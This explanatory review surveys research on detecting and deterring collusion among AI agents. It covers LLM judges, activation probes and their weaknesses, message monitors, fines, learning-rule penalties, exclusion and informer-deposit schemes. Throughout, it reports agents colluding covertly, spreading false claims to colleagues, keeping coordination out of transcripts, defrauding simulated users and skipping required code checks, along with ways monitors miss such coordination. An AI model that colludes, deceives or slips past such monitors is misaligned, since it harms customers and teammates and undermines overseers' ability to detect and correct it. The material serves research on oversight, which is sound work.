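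Talk also did not reliably match results across the 19 models. The correlation between the rise in the judge's rating and the rise in coalition advantage was −0.24, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also tried three persuasion tactics with three models and three communication networks, and they report that persuasion lowered the coalition's regret in most networks. But their table of raw averages shows lower regret than in the control in only 13 of the 27 combinations. In the meeting task, colluders repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability. More agents believed it as more colluders joined in, but the team's score suffered less than the spread of the belief would suggest.

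When asked whether collusion had occurred, the judge agreed with human raters almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Three people rated the same 36 conversations as the judge. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the consensus of two of them, compared with 0.67 for the third person. The judge did worse when asked whether agents had tried to tamper with decisions in other channels (0.42 compared with 0.66), though with so few conversations the difference could be due to chance. Reading messages more accurately would probably help the judge a little, but even an accurate reading of a plan isn't evidence that anyone carried it out.

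Actions are better evidence of harm, but they are very noisy. In the larger test of GPT-4.1-mini, the average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which implies that the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. A coalition advantage of 2 or 3 points in a single run is therefore very weak evidence about the two agents involved. The measure is much better suited to comparing models over many runs than to deciding whether to fine a particular pair.

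Reading agents' messages can still help stop a coalition. In 40 pairs of Jira runs, the researchers told agents running GPT-5.4-mini to collude. In one run of each pair, they added a monitor that could read the private channel and posted any suspicious exchange on the team's public board. With the monitor, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 points, without any fine. However, the researchers had told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would presumably also flag two honest agents that privately sorted out a clash. Because every team had instructions to collude, the test could not measure the false positive rate.

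### Reading the agents' activations

If messages can mislead and actions are noisy, a monitor might do better by reading the agents' internal activations. Rose and colleagues tested their probes, which do this, on NARCBench, a benchmark they built. Its core is a set of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, in which some members have instructions to secretly steer the decision. A second set has six other kinds of task, including code review and news editing. In the third set, agents play blackjack, and colluders share information about the cards through public signals.

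The researchers trained the probes only on the committees, then applied them unchanged to the other tasks, using four models with publicly available weights. They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On blackjack, the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without help. Even after seeing examples from the probes' training data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

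The harder problem is combining the probes' scores when nobody knows which agents collude, if any do. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which makes 11 groups for four agents. For each group, a monitor can estimate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these scores if the group colludes ÷ probability of these scores if nobody colludes

Suppose four agents have individual ratios of 8, 5, 0.5 and 0.2, and their scores are independent. A group's ratio is then the product of its members' ratios. Of the 11 possible groups of two or more agents, the first two agents have the highest ratio, 40, while the average over all the groups is 7.5. The highest ratio points to a particular pair, but searching many groups turns up more coincidences, so this test needs a higher threshold. Averaging is more conservative, but it dilutes the evidence when only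 one pair colludes. No known test is best in every case, and Rose and colleagues found that none of their methods performed best on every task.

A monitor can also use these ratios to watch a conversation as it unfolds. For one fixed group, it starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. If the agents are honest, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole conversation is acceptable, the monitor can therefore raise a flag when the total reaches 100. If each round's observation is three times as likely under collusion as under honesty, the total passes 100 in the fifth round, when it reaches 3⁵ = 243. The limit on false alarms holds only if the monitor knows how honest agents' scores vary.

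Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that began colluding without being instructed to. In one such environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have found very little. The probes picked up part of the signal there, but less than with instructed colluders. This suggests the probes had partly learned to recognise something specific to agents instructed to collude.

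### Instruction or decision

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* suggested that the probes might be detecting the instruction to collude. In the existing tests, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could get an excellent score by recognising it, even if the probe could not tell whether the agent had decided to follow it.

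To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman simulated 2,500 committee discussions using the 50 scenarios from NARCBench. In each discussion, three to eight agents talk for four rounds, then vote between a fair option and one that the evidence does not support. Colluders receive a private brief to push the unsupported option without anyone noticing. Refusers receive the same brief plus a note that they have decided not to follow it. In their private replies, they refused in 681 of 706 cases.

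A NARCBench probe trained with the published recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe by including refusers and other innocent groups among the honest examples. This probe separated colluders from refusers almost perfectly, but it no longer did so when the researchers deleted the brief and private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again.

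| Probe | AUROC for colluders and refusers | After deleting the brief and private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Published NARCBench recipe | 0.46 | |
| Stronger probe, with refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The drop from 1.00 to 0.61 suggests that even the stronger probe relied mostly on the prompt. But deleting the brief also gives the probe an unfamiliar kind of input, which could explain some of the drop. In repeat tests on a code-review task and on two other models, AUROCs stayed higher, between 0.75 and 0.80.

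Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the context intact. Some colluders received the brief but made no private deal and did not vote for the unsupported option. At a threshold that flagged 1% of non-colluding episodes, the stronger probe flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the brief.

A second published detector, AcMAS, had a similar problem. It looks for agents whose internal state differs from that of ordinary agents. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it because its code is not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

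### What this does to the reported accuracy

The scores near 1.00 from Rose and colleagues are still valid measures of how well probes separate teams with colluding instructions from teams without them, but they do not show that probes can separate agents that collude from agents that received the same instruction and declined. Mohsin and Rahman tested committees and code reviews, so the size of the effect in the blackjack game is unknown, but the colluders in that game were also instructed to collude.

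Scoring a discussion late can also inflate accuracy. The committee part of NARCBench scores a discussion after the vote, when the result is already visible. Mohsin and Rahman found that a trivial rule, which flags a committee if anyone votes for the unsupported option, reaches an AUROC of 0.990 at that point. The rule cannot be applied before the vote, which is when an operator needs a warning to prevent harm. The operator also needs to know about attempts that fail.

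AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Before the vote, and with all the innocent groups included, the published recipe had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught only 6% of the attempts at a 1% false positive rate. The stronger probe caught 86%, although much of that came from recognising the brief.

Comparisons between the probe and monitors that read messages also need care, because the public messages contained little evidence of collusion, while the probe had access to agents that had just read a secret instruction. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the unsupported option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the position every agent had taken in every public message, and it caught only 5% of attempts at the same false positive rate.

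### Is the decision visible at all?

In a further set of discussions, every selected agent received the collusion brief and the sentence "whether you go along is your decision". By the broadest count, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest cases distinguished joiners from refusers in unfamiliar scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. Both groups had received the same instructions, so the probe could not rely on them, and the result is good evidence that the activations carry some information about the decision.

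The probe was much weaker as a monitor, however. At a 1% false positive rate, even the best version caught only 45% of committee attempts before the vote, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private. The same ambiguity had made the actions and messages hard to judge.

Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it pursued their goal without any instruction in its prompt. The stronger probe distinguished these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, which shows that the probe responds to more than the text of an instruction. At its usual threshold, it flagged every run with a colluding coalition, but also 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The probe trained on agents' choices flagged no honest runs, but only 14% of the colluding ones.

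The researchers think collusion probes mainly detect an active goal to collude that the agent has not refused. One experiment gives this some causal support. When the researchers erased the stronger probe's signal from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random signal of the same kind did not reduce the success rate. The fine-tuning test is less conclusive, because the colluders' replies may have left some other trace in the model that the probe detected.

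A probe of this kind could help an operator who cannot see an agent's instructions, for instance because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document the agent read. The operator would want to know about that instruction even if the agent refused it. But a penalty based on the same flag could punish an agent for an instruction it refused, as the operator wanted. The operator would do better to treat the flag as a reason to examine the agent's choices and their effect on the team's score.

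It may also miss agents that collude without being told to. Mohsin and Rahman's stronger probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) on recorded cases in which agents had begun to collude on their own and discussed it openly. A simple classifier that counted the words in the agents' messages reached 0.89.

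## How large a fine must be to remove the gain

To deter collusion, a fine has to cover what an agent gained in the rounds when the monitor missed its collusion, as well as in the round when the agent was caught. Every monitor misses some collusion, so a fine that takes back only the gain from the round when the agent was caught leaves collusion profitable on average.

### The deterrence condition

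Suppose a monitor catches colluding firms with probability p in each round and fines each of them F. Collusion pays no better than competition if

p × F ≥ collusive gain

In the worked example, each firm's gain at the monopoly price is 33.75 − 22.30 = 11.45 per round. If p is 0.25, the fine must be at least 11.45 ÷ 0.25, or 45.8. That is more than a firm earns in the round, so the firm would have to draw on savings to pay it.

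The required fine is the same if the first fine ends the cartel. The firms would then collude for four rounds on average, including the one in which the monitor catches them. Each would gain 4 × 11.45 = 45.8 and lose all of it to the fine.

The fine has to be much larger if the monitor acts late. Suppose it examines the record only once, after ten rounds of collusion, and has a 25% chance of opening a case. Each firm has gained 114.5 by then, so the fine must be at least 458. Simulated agents usually also give later payoffs less weight. If an agent values each round 5% less than the one before, the ten rounds of gains are worth 91.9 to it at the start, and a fine due in the eleventh round must be about 614 to outweigh them.

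Idowu and colleagues suggest penalising learning agents for recent rounds as well as the current one. Without this look-back window, a monitor that based its fine on a single round's gain would set the fine ten times too low in this example.

### Fines set as a share of profit

A regulator that cannot work out the collusive gain may still know a firm's profit and fine it a share of that. In the worked example, collusion at the monopoly price stops paying when

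p × fine rate × 33.75 ≥ 11.45

which means that p × fine rate must be at least 0.34. For the DeepSeek agents, which gained only 5.06 on a profit of 27.36, the product needs to reach only 0.185.

| Fine, as a share of the round's profit | Detection probability needed at the monopoly price | Detection probability needed for the DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
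| 100% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

These figures are an illustration for one market and assume that the monitor never fines an honest firm. Wrongful fines would raise the figures by making honesty less profitable. The figures would also be higher in a market where competition leaves firms with almost no profit. Nearly all of a colluder's profit would then come from collusion, and even a 100% fine would deter only if detection were almost certain.

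A fine set as a share of profit also gives a cartel no reason to moderate its price. If the chance of detection is the same at every price, the firms expect to keep the same fraction of their profit whatever they charge, so the monopoly price still earns them the most. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* bases one of its enforcement schemes on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone do not change the cartel's price either. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price, and they lower it further when the damages multiple or the chance of detection is higher.

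In a simplified calculation for the worked example, a firm that the monitor catches must pay three times its overcharge. The overcharge is the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price of 1.473, multiplied by the units it sold. With a detection probability of 0.25, the best joint price for the two firms falls from 1.925 to about 1.67. Each firm then keeps about 23.0 per round on average after fines, barely more than the 22.30 it would earn by competing. A fine of about 3.6 times the overcharge would remove the gain at every price. The drawback is that the regulator has to know the competitive price.

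Fines can also rise with each offence, as in the escalating schedule that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested on language models.

### Poorer without being deterred

A fine can leave colluders worse off in the rounds when they are caught and still be too small to deter them. Suppose the fine is 30 and the detection probability is 0.25. A colluding firm keeps 3.75 in a round when the monitor catches it, about a sixth of what it would earn by competing. But its fines average 7.50 per round, which leaves it with an average of 26.25. Over 300 rounds it accumulates 7,875, compared with 6,690 for a firm that competes. Looking only at the rounds with fines would therefore make collusion seem unprofitable when it is not.

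A fine that deters everyone brings in no money, so the total collected in fines is a poor measure of success. The would-be colluders lose only the gain they would have made by colluding.

The deterrence condition also assumes that agents respond to how a fine changes their payoffs. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of language-model agents that check each other's code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the log is always too large to send through the channel between them. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the actual quality of the work. Most of the work is good, so agents usually earn more by breaking the rule and accepting it.

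Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono began deducting 10 points for every acceptance without the log. The deduction cancelled the reward each time, so accepting no longer earned more points than rejecting. Pairs running GPT-6-Luna still accepted each other's work in 66% of episodes, compared with 83% without the penalty. The rates for pairs running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite hardly changed (100% and 98%).

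These agents saw only a lower score. When Cahyono added an audit message that named the violation, collusion fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models. The test covered 15 pairs per model and only four episodes after the penalty began, so the agents had little time to adjust. Even so, a penalty that is in theory large enough to remove the gain can lower agents' earnings without changing their behaviour, especially if nobody tells them what it is for.

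### Penalties in the learning rule

A Q-learning agent needs no explanation, because the penalty directly changes the numbers it uses to choose. After each round, the agent updates its estimate of how valuable its action was in that situation:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit − penalty + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. If α is 0.15, a single fine of 45.8 lowers the estimate by about 6.9. Over many rounds the average penalty is what counts, much as in the deterrence condition. However, the agent updates an estimate only when it takes the action. One large fine can therefore put it off a price for a long time, even if that price would still pay on average.

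Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) ran an early test of such a penalty in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*. They simulated two competing platforms that each charge both buyers and sellers. Users can benefit from others on their own side, as in online games, or on the other side, as in video streaming. When either benefit was strong, the profit-gain index rose above 0.7, compared with about 0.3 in the same market without these network effects.

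The penalty applies to any price above the average of the two platforms' prices:

penalty = ρ × (excess of the buyer price over the average + excess of the seller price over the average)

A price below the average counts as an excess of zero, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The index fell steeply as ρ increased, reaching 0.3 when ρ was about 0.2 in the market with same-side benefits and about 0.3 in the one with cross-side benefits. Extreme values of ρ could push the index below zero. The index measures market profit before the penalty, so at 0.3 the platforms' pre-penalty profit was still above the competitive benchmark.

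However, this penalty depends on the difference between prices, not on how high they are. If both firms in the worked example charge 1.925, the average is also 1.925 and neither pays anything. If one then cuts its price to 1.66, the average falls to 1.79 and the undercut firm, still charging 1.925, pays the penalty. The penalty probably reduced collusion by making it costly to be the first to raise a price, but it does not penalise two agents that already charge the same high price.

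Chica and colleagues call the method "very basic". It would work only if regulators enforced it, and they would have to choose ρ separately for each market. Because δ was only 0.05 in this experiment, a penalty that arrived one round late would have had a twentieth of the weight of an immediate one.

### Changing the game

Instead of fining agents for colluding, a designer can change the rules so that they gain less from it. Any fine still needed to deter collusion can then be smaller. Foxabbott and colleagues applied their definition of collusion to games in which agents see only part of what is happening, and gave theoretical and experimental evidence that three ways of changing the game reduce collusion.

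Human markets offer examples of measures against collusion other than fines. Idowu and colleagues point out that sealed bids make a cartel harder to hold together, because a member can undercut the others without their noticing at once. In a case about container shipping, the European Commission imposed no fines but made the companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, which they had been using to signal increases to each other.

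A platform can also make undercutting more rewarding. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) trained Q-learning sellers on a platform that used their current prices to decide which seller to show to customers, then tested them in a market without that rule. Their profit-gain index was 0.07, compared with 0.88 for sellers trained without the rule. When the platform also took past prices into account, the index was 0.04. Under the simpler rule, though, one seller charged about 1.45 and the other 1.72, so some customers still paid well above the competitive price of 1.473.

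In Cahyono's code-checking task, the agents colluded because they could not follow one of the rules. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding read the complete logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Removing the limit worked in all three models, without a fine or a monitor. A designer can do the same only where collusion has this kind of cause, but firms in a market collude because higher prices raise their profits.

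### Penalising retaliation

In the worked example, undercutting the monopoly price earns a firm about 7.5 more in that round. If its rival responds with just one round of competitive pricing, the firm loses 11.45 in the next round, so a patient firm does better by keeping the monopoly price. If the rival never responded, undercutting would always be profitable.

Sivachandran and Paleja's main proposal, published in September 2026, aims to stop agents from learning that response. Their method is called CURB, and it penalises an agent for treating a rival differently after a price cut. It works as follows:

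1. Over the last 500 rounds, it classifies each of the rival's prices as a cut if the price was below the recent median, and as cooperative otherwise.
2. It works out how often the agent chose each of its own prices in the round after a cut, and how often after a cooperative price.
3. It adds up the absolute differences between these two sets of frequencies and halves the total. The result, called the total variation distance, is 0 if the agent ignores the rival's last move and 1 if its choices after the two kinds of price never overlap.
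4. It subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent chooses between a high and a low price, and charges the high one 90% of the time after a cooperative price but only 20% of the time after a cut. The distance between the two responses is (0.7 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.7. Sivachandran and Paleja measure rewards in units of monopoly profit, so with λ at 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14% of monopoly profit. In the worked example, that is 4.7 per round.

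Two agents could escape this penalty by always charging the monopoly price, whatever the other did. CURB therefore also uses belief injection, which gives each agent five invented experiences every 100 rounds. In each, the agent undercuts its rival, earns the full profit from doing so and suffers no retaliation.

### What the proof covers

The theory concerns plans that the economist Dilip Abreu called simple penal codes. Such a plan sets out what everyone normally does and how the others respond if a particular player deviates. It is stable if no player would gain more from deviating than they would lose from the response.

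The proof has two main steps. If retaliation deters a player, it must cost that player something, and it can do so only if the rival behaves differently after a deviation. The distance must therefore be at least

ε = (1 − δ) × loss from punishment ÷ payoff range

where the payoff range is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit in a round. Now suppose an agent retaliates, and compare it with an agent that always behaves as if its rival had cooperated. The second agent might earn less, but by no more than the payoff range per round, and it pays no penalty. It therefore comes out ahead if

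λ > payoff range ÷ (ε − 2 × error rate)

where the error rate is how often the method misclassifies the rival's moves. From this, Sivachandran and Paleja conclude that the learning process cannot settle on a simple penal code that involves any punishment.

The guarantee applies to two players who each have a finite number of actions and whose behaviour depends only on a fixed summary of the history. The error rate must be below half of ε. The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because two agents can still keep a high price without any threat. It also doesn't cover belief injection.

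It doesn't cover the experiments either. In the two-firm Bertrand market, the payoff range is about one monopoly profit, so λ would have to be above 1 even in the most favourable case. With the experiments' δ of 0.95, and a permanent return to competition as the punishment, λ would have to be about 3. Sivachandran and Paleja tested no λ above 0.5.

One step in the proof is also questionable. It assumes that an agent would compare whole strategies and switch to one with a lower penalty, but ordinary Q-learning compares individual actions and might never make that switch. The researchers note that once an agent's behaviour has settled, the penalty is the same whichever action it takes next. The penalty therefore does not change which action looks best.

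### What happened to prices and customers

The evidence for CURB therefore comes from its experiments, which are encouraging. The two-firm Bertrand test used 20 pairs of Q-learning agents per condition. Without intervention, prices averaged about 1.82 and the profit-gain index was 0.88. With λ at 0.2 or 0.5, both firms' prices ended at about 1.47 and the index was below 0.01. A λ of 0.05 made little difference.

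Both parts of the method were necessary. With λ at 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and belief injection alone barely changed it. With λ at 0.5, the combination also brought the index close to zero in a market with three firms and in a Cournot market. The combination substantially reduced collusion among agents that used small neural networks instead of tables of values.

When converted into the worked example's currency, each firm's profit fell from about 32.4 to 22.3 per round. The agents earned less than undetected colluders and about the same as honest competitors. The penalty was only a term in the learning signal, so no firm paid a fine.

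Sivachandran and Paleja count an outcome as collusive only if it also leaves a third party worse off than competition would. They didn't measure the effect on customers in their experiments, but inferred it from the index. By the standard surplus formula, a fall in price from 1.82 to 1.47 in this market is worth about 31 per round to customers, while the two firms together lose about 20.

The benefit might be smaller outside a simulation with constant costs. The penalty would also discourage a petrol station from matching its rival's price cut, because matching is a response to the rival's last move. The researchers suggest adjusting the definition of a cut so that the penalty applies only to harmful patterns, but that would require knowing which patterns are harmful.

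### Whether retaliation is what keeps prices high

CURB's theory assumes that Q-learning agents keep prices high by threatening to retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja describe this as a modelling assumption based on Calvano and colleagues' experiment with a forced price cut.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes that reading. In its tests, trained agents retaliated against any unfamiliar price, including an increase that would have helped both firms. When the agents faced an opponent that did punish undercutting, they undercut it anyway and accepted permanent punishment. Such agents probably don't keep their prices high out of fear of retaliation.

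Chica and colleagues also found profits well above the competitive benchmark, and the low δ in their experiment makes fear of future losses an unlikely explanation. In the worked example, which uses a different market, an agent with a δ of 0.05 would value the loss from a permanent return to competition at only 0.6, far less than the 7.5 it could gain by undercutting once. The trading agents that Koulouris and Campajola studied did deter a deviation, so whether fear of future losses sustains high profits may depend on the learning algorithm and the market.

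If the threat of retaliation is not what keeps prices high, CURB may instead work because the penalty disturbs the rules the agents have learned, while the agents learn from the invented experiences that undercutting is profitable.

The dispute also matters for ordinary fines, which deter an agent only if it connects the loss with the earlier choice that led to it. An agent that ignores a rival's punishment may also ignore a regulator's fine, unless the fine comes soon enough to lower the value the agent assigns to the fined action.

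## Exclusion, deposits and rewards for informers

Operators can't always collect a fine from an AI agent, and some agents keep colluding even when a fine cancels their gain. But an operator usually controls which tools agents can use and which agents can take part, so it can penalise colluders by restricting their tools or excluding them. It can also reward a colluder for reporting the others.

### What exclusion costs a colluder

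Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion. In the mildest, the agent keeps working, but only on low-value transactions and under closer scrutiny. The operator can also suspend it for a fixed time, or ban it permanently after repeated or severe violations. Human institutions impose similar penalties. The World Bank has barred one company from its projects for two years and another for four and a half, in both cases partly for collusion.

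A suspended firm loses the profit it would have earned by competing. In the worked example that is 22.30 per round, so a five-round suspension costs it 111.5. Colluding at the monopoly price earns 11.45 more per round than competing, or 114.5 more over ten rounds. A firm that colludes for ten rounds and is then suspended for five therefore earns 337.5, slightly more than the 334.5 it would have earned by competing for all fifteen. If it had colluded for all fifteen without being caught, it would have earned 506. With a sixth round of suspension, it would earn less than a firm that competed throughout.

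These figures assume that the monitor always catches the cartel. If it catches only half of such cartels, the suspension has to last at least 11 rounds. Delay also weakens the penalty. For an agent that values each round 5% less than the one before, a suspension that starts in round 11 has to last nine rounds, even if detection is certain.

A permanent ban costs more, by an amount that depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future. With a δ of 0.95, losing the competitive profit forever costs a firm 446, equal to the gain from 39 rounds of collusion. With the δ of 0.05 that Chica and colleagues used, it costs only 23.5, or about two rounds of gain. A ban also has less effect near the end of a run, when little profit is left to lose.

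Exclusion takes away only what an agent would have earned honestly while excluded. In a market where competition leaves firms almost no profit, a suspended colluder therefore loses very little compared with an honest firm, however long the suspension lasts.

Exclusion can also hurt customers. Suppose the platform suspends only one of the two firms in the worked example. By the same demand formula, the remaining firm's best price is about 1.80, at which it earns 55.2 per round, far more than the 33.75 it earned in the cartel. Customers are slightly worse off than under the cartel, because the lower price does not make up for having only one product to choose from. If the platform suspended the firms one after the other, both could earn more overall than if they had competed throughout. Exclusion is better suited to markets with many sellers.

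### Losing reputation or tools

A platform can instead keep a trust score for each agent and make agents with low scores less likely to win valuable transactions. If a low score cost a firm a fifth of its competitive profit, the firm would lose 4.46 per round, and it would take 26 rounds to cancel its gain from ten rounds of collusion. This penalty is slow, but customers still have a choice of sellers.

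An operator can also remove the means of colluding, for example by closing a communication channel, cutting off shared memory or revoking a tool. In the worked example, a firm that can no longer collude loses 11.45 per round, but it still earns the competitive profit and keeps its past gains. It is therefore poorer than an undetected colluder but not poorer than an honest firm, unless it also needed the tool for honest work. Closing a channel would not affect tacit colluders that only watch each other's prices.

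Colluders who do rely on a channel can gain a lot from it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (*When AI Agents Collude Online*, 2026) simulated a social network in which ten fraudsters tried to persuade 100 ordinary users to send them money. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 41% of users lost money if the fraudsters could share information privately, compared with 17% if they could not. The fraudsters in the second group lacked a channel from the start, so the experiment does not show what happens when an operator closes one after the colluders have made their plans.

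Someone must have the power to impose these penalties. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation can control every agent only if it runs the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, control depends on the rules they have agreed. The open internet has no central authority. An excluded agent might also return under another name.

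### Paying a colluder to inform

Competition authorities often find cartels by offering leniency to a member that confesses. When the truck maker MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, it received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The Commission fined other members of the cartel a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first agent to confess receives the largest benefit.

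*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind for embodied agents, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Collusion among such agents is hard to detect from behaviour, since a robot arm that drops an object may be sabotaging the task or may have misjudged its grip. The scheme rewards agents for reporting collusion instead of forbidding it. Every agent pays an honesty deposit on joining and gets it back on leaving, but the deposits of any colluders go to the first member of their group to report them.

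A report works as follows:

1. The informer tells the system's manager how many agents are colluding. It signs the message with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed without revealing who, and gives a payment address that it will use only once.
2. The manager sets up a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, and puts the reward into it. The informer adds a reporting deposit of the same size as its honesty deposit.
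3. The informer says what the colluders plan to do and who they are.
4. The manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report described.
5. If they do, the contract pays the reward and returns the reporting deposit. If they don't, the informer loses the reporting deposit.

The manager confiscates the informer's honesty deposit and returns it as part of the reward, so that the informer looks like any other colluder to outsiders.

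### When informing pays

If n agents collude and each has paid a deposit D, the informer gains (n − 1) × D. Liu and colleagues require this to be at least as much as a colluder would earn in total:

(n − 1) × D ≥ (M/N + S) × u + k × c

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of agents, so M/N is an honest agent's share. S is the number of extra tasks the colluder obtains, and u is the profit on each task. In the last term, which covers shirking, k is the number of tasks the colluder is paid for but doesn't do, and c is the cost it saves on each.

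Suppose five robots share 60 tasks, and each task earns a profit of 10. If all five are honest, each does 12 tasks and earns 120. If three collude and take all the work, each of the three does 20 tasks and earns 200. The condition becomes 2 × D ≥ 200, so the deposit D must be at least 100. The table assumes a deposit of 100 and a manager that confirms the report quickly enough for everyone to get a fair share of the work.

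| Outcome | Informer | Each other colluder | Each honest robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody colludes | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Three collude and nobody reports | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Three collude and one reports | 320 | 20 | 120 |

The two colluders that stayed loyal end up poorer than the honest robots beside them, and poorer than if they had colluded undetected or been honest themselves. The informer ends up richest, although it also joined the coalition. This rewards a robot for persuading others to collude and then reporting them.

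The condition is stricter than it needs to be. An informer keeps its ordinary earnings of 120 and gives up only the extra 80 from collusion, so a deposit of 40 would already make informing pay. Liu and colleagues nevertheless go further, to cover the case in which just two agents share all the tasks between them. That gives

D ≥ (M ÷ 2) × u

which is 300 in the example. This is N/2 times what an honest agent earns over the whole run, so in a system of ten agents each would have to deposit five times its total earnings before starting work.

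### The colluders' counter-deposit

Colluders can try to protect themselves against informers with a deposit of their own. Each member pays money to an intermediary before joining, and the other members receive that money if the member informs. In the example the reward is 200, so losing a deposit of more than 200 would make informing unprofitable for any member the others could identify as the informer.

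Liu and colleagues reply that the other colluders can't identify the informer, because the ring signature and the one-time address hide its identity even from the manager. Nobody therefore knows whose counter-deposit to take. They put the chance of a correct guess at one in ten when there are ten possible signers.

However, usually only the colluders know about the plan, so a coalition of three has three suspects. In a coalition of two, each member knows that it did not inform and can work out who did, unless an outsider might have learned of the plan. Colluders could also agree that everyone loses their counter-deposit if anyone informs, which would deter informing even if the informer could not be identified. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may work less well when agents can coordinate strongly outside it.

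### False and late reports

An agent might accuse honest agents to collect their deposits. If the manager wrongly accepts such a report with probability q, the expected profit is

q × (n − 1) × D − (1 − q) × D

where n − 1 is the number of agents accused. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable. But the reward grows in proportion to the deposit, so its size has no effect on whether a false report pays. What counts is whether q is above 1/n. In the example, falsely accusing two robots pays if the manager would believe the report more than a third of the time. Accusing nine agents pays if the manager would believe it more than a tenth of the time.

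A report succeeds only if the accused agents then act as described, which should keep q low. This also creates a risk for truthful informers, because their reports fail if the colluders abandon the plan. Liu and colleagues answer that any colluder that withdrew would forfeit its counter-deposit to the informer as compensation. This protects informers only if the colluders have set up counter-deposits.

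The scheme pays nothing for reports made after the collusion has begun to cause damage, because otherwise an agent could profit from the collusion and then collect the reward. The drawback is that nobody has a reason to reveal a cartel that is already running, which is what the Commission rewarded MAN for doing.

### How the simulated agents responded

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents over 1,000 time steps, with a payment of 100 per task and deposits of 1,000. Two to five agents colluded, either by leaving the best tasks to each other or by having one colluder physically block the other agents.

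| Situation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No collusion | 70.5% |
| Colluders monopolise tasks | 71.7% to 73.5% |
| Colluders block others | 62.3% to 72.3% |
| Either kind, with one valid report | 70.5% to 70.6% |

Monopolising tasks slightly increased the total work done. The colluders earned noticeably more than the other agents until someone reported them. After a valid report, the informer earned the most and the other colluders lost their deposits. Honest agents earned about 7,000 and false reporters about 6,000, a difference equal to the reporting deposit that false reporters lost. But the manager rejected every false report, so the test did not cover a manager that makes mistakes.

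In these runs the experimenters decided in advance how many agents would report, so the completion rates show what happens once an agent informs, not whether agents would choose to. A test that varied the deposit and let language models decide whether to collude provides better evidence. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. At the models' least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion among agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 63% of those running DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded and stopped only at 2,000. With more random outputs, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in every model.

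The reward and the anonymity both reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised the collusion rate among the DeepSeek agents from 63% to 85%. Without a reward, their collusion rose again at very high deposits, to 53% at 4,000. A larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive to a payoff-maximising agent, so this rise suggests that the models were not simply calculating their payoffs.

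Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 and describe this as consistent with their theory. But their formula requires about 35,000 for the guarantee to hold, even counting only the tasks that the agents completed. The experiments used smaller deposits, so they do not test the guarantee. Those deposits may work because the agents' extra profit from collusion is small, or because language models act more cautiously than the theory assumes.

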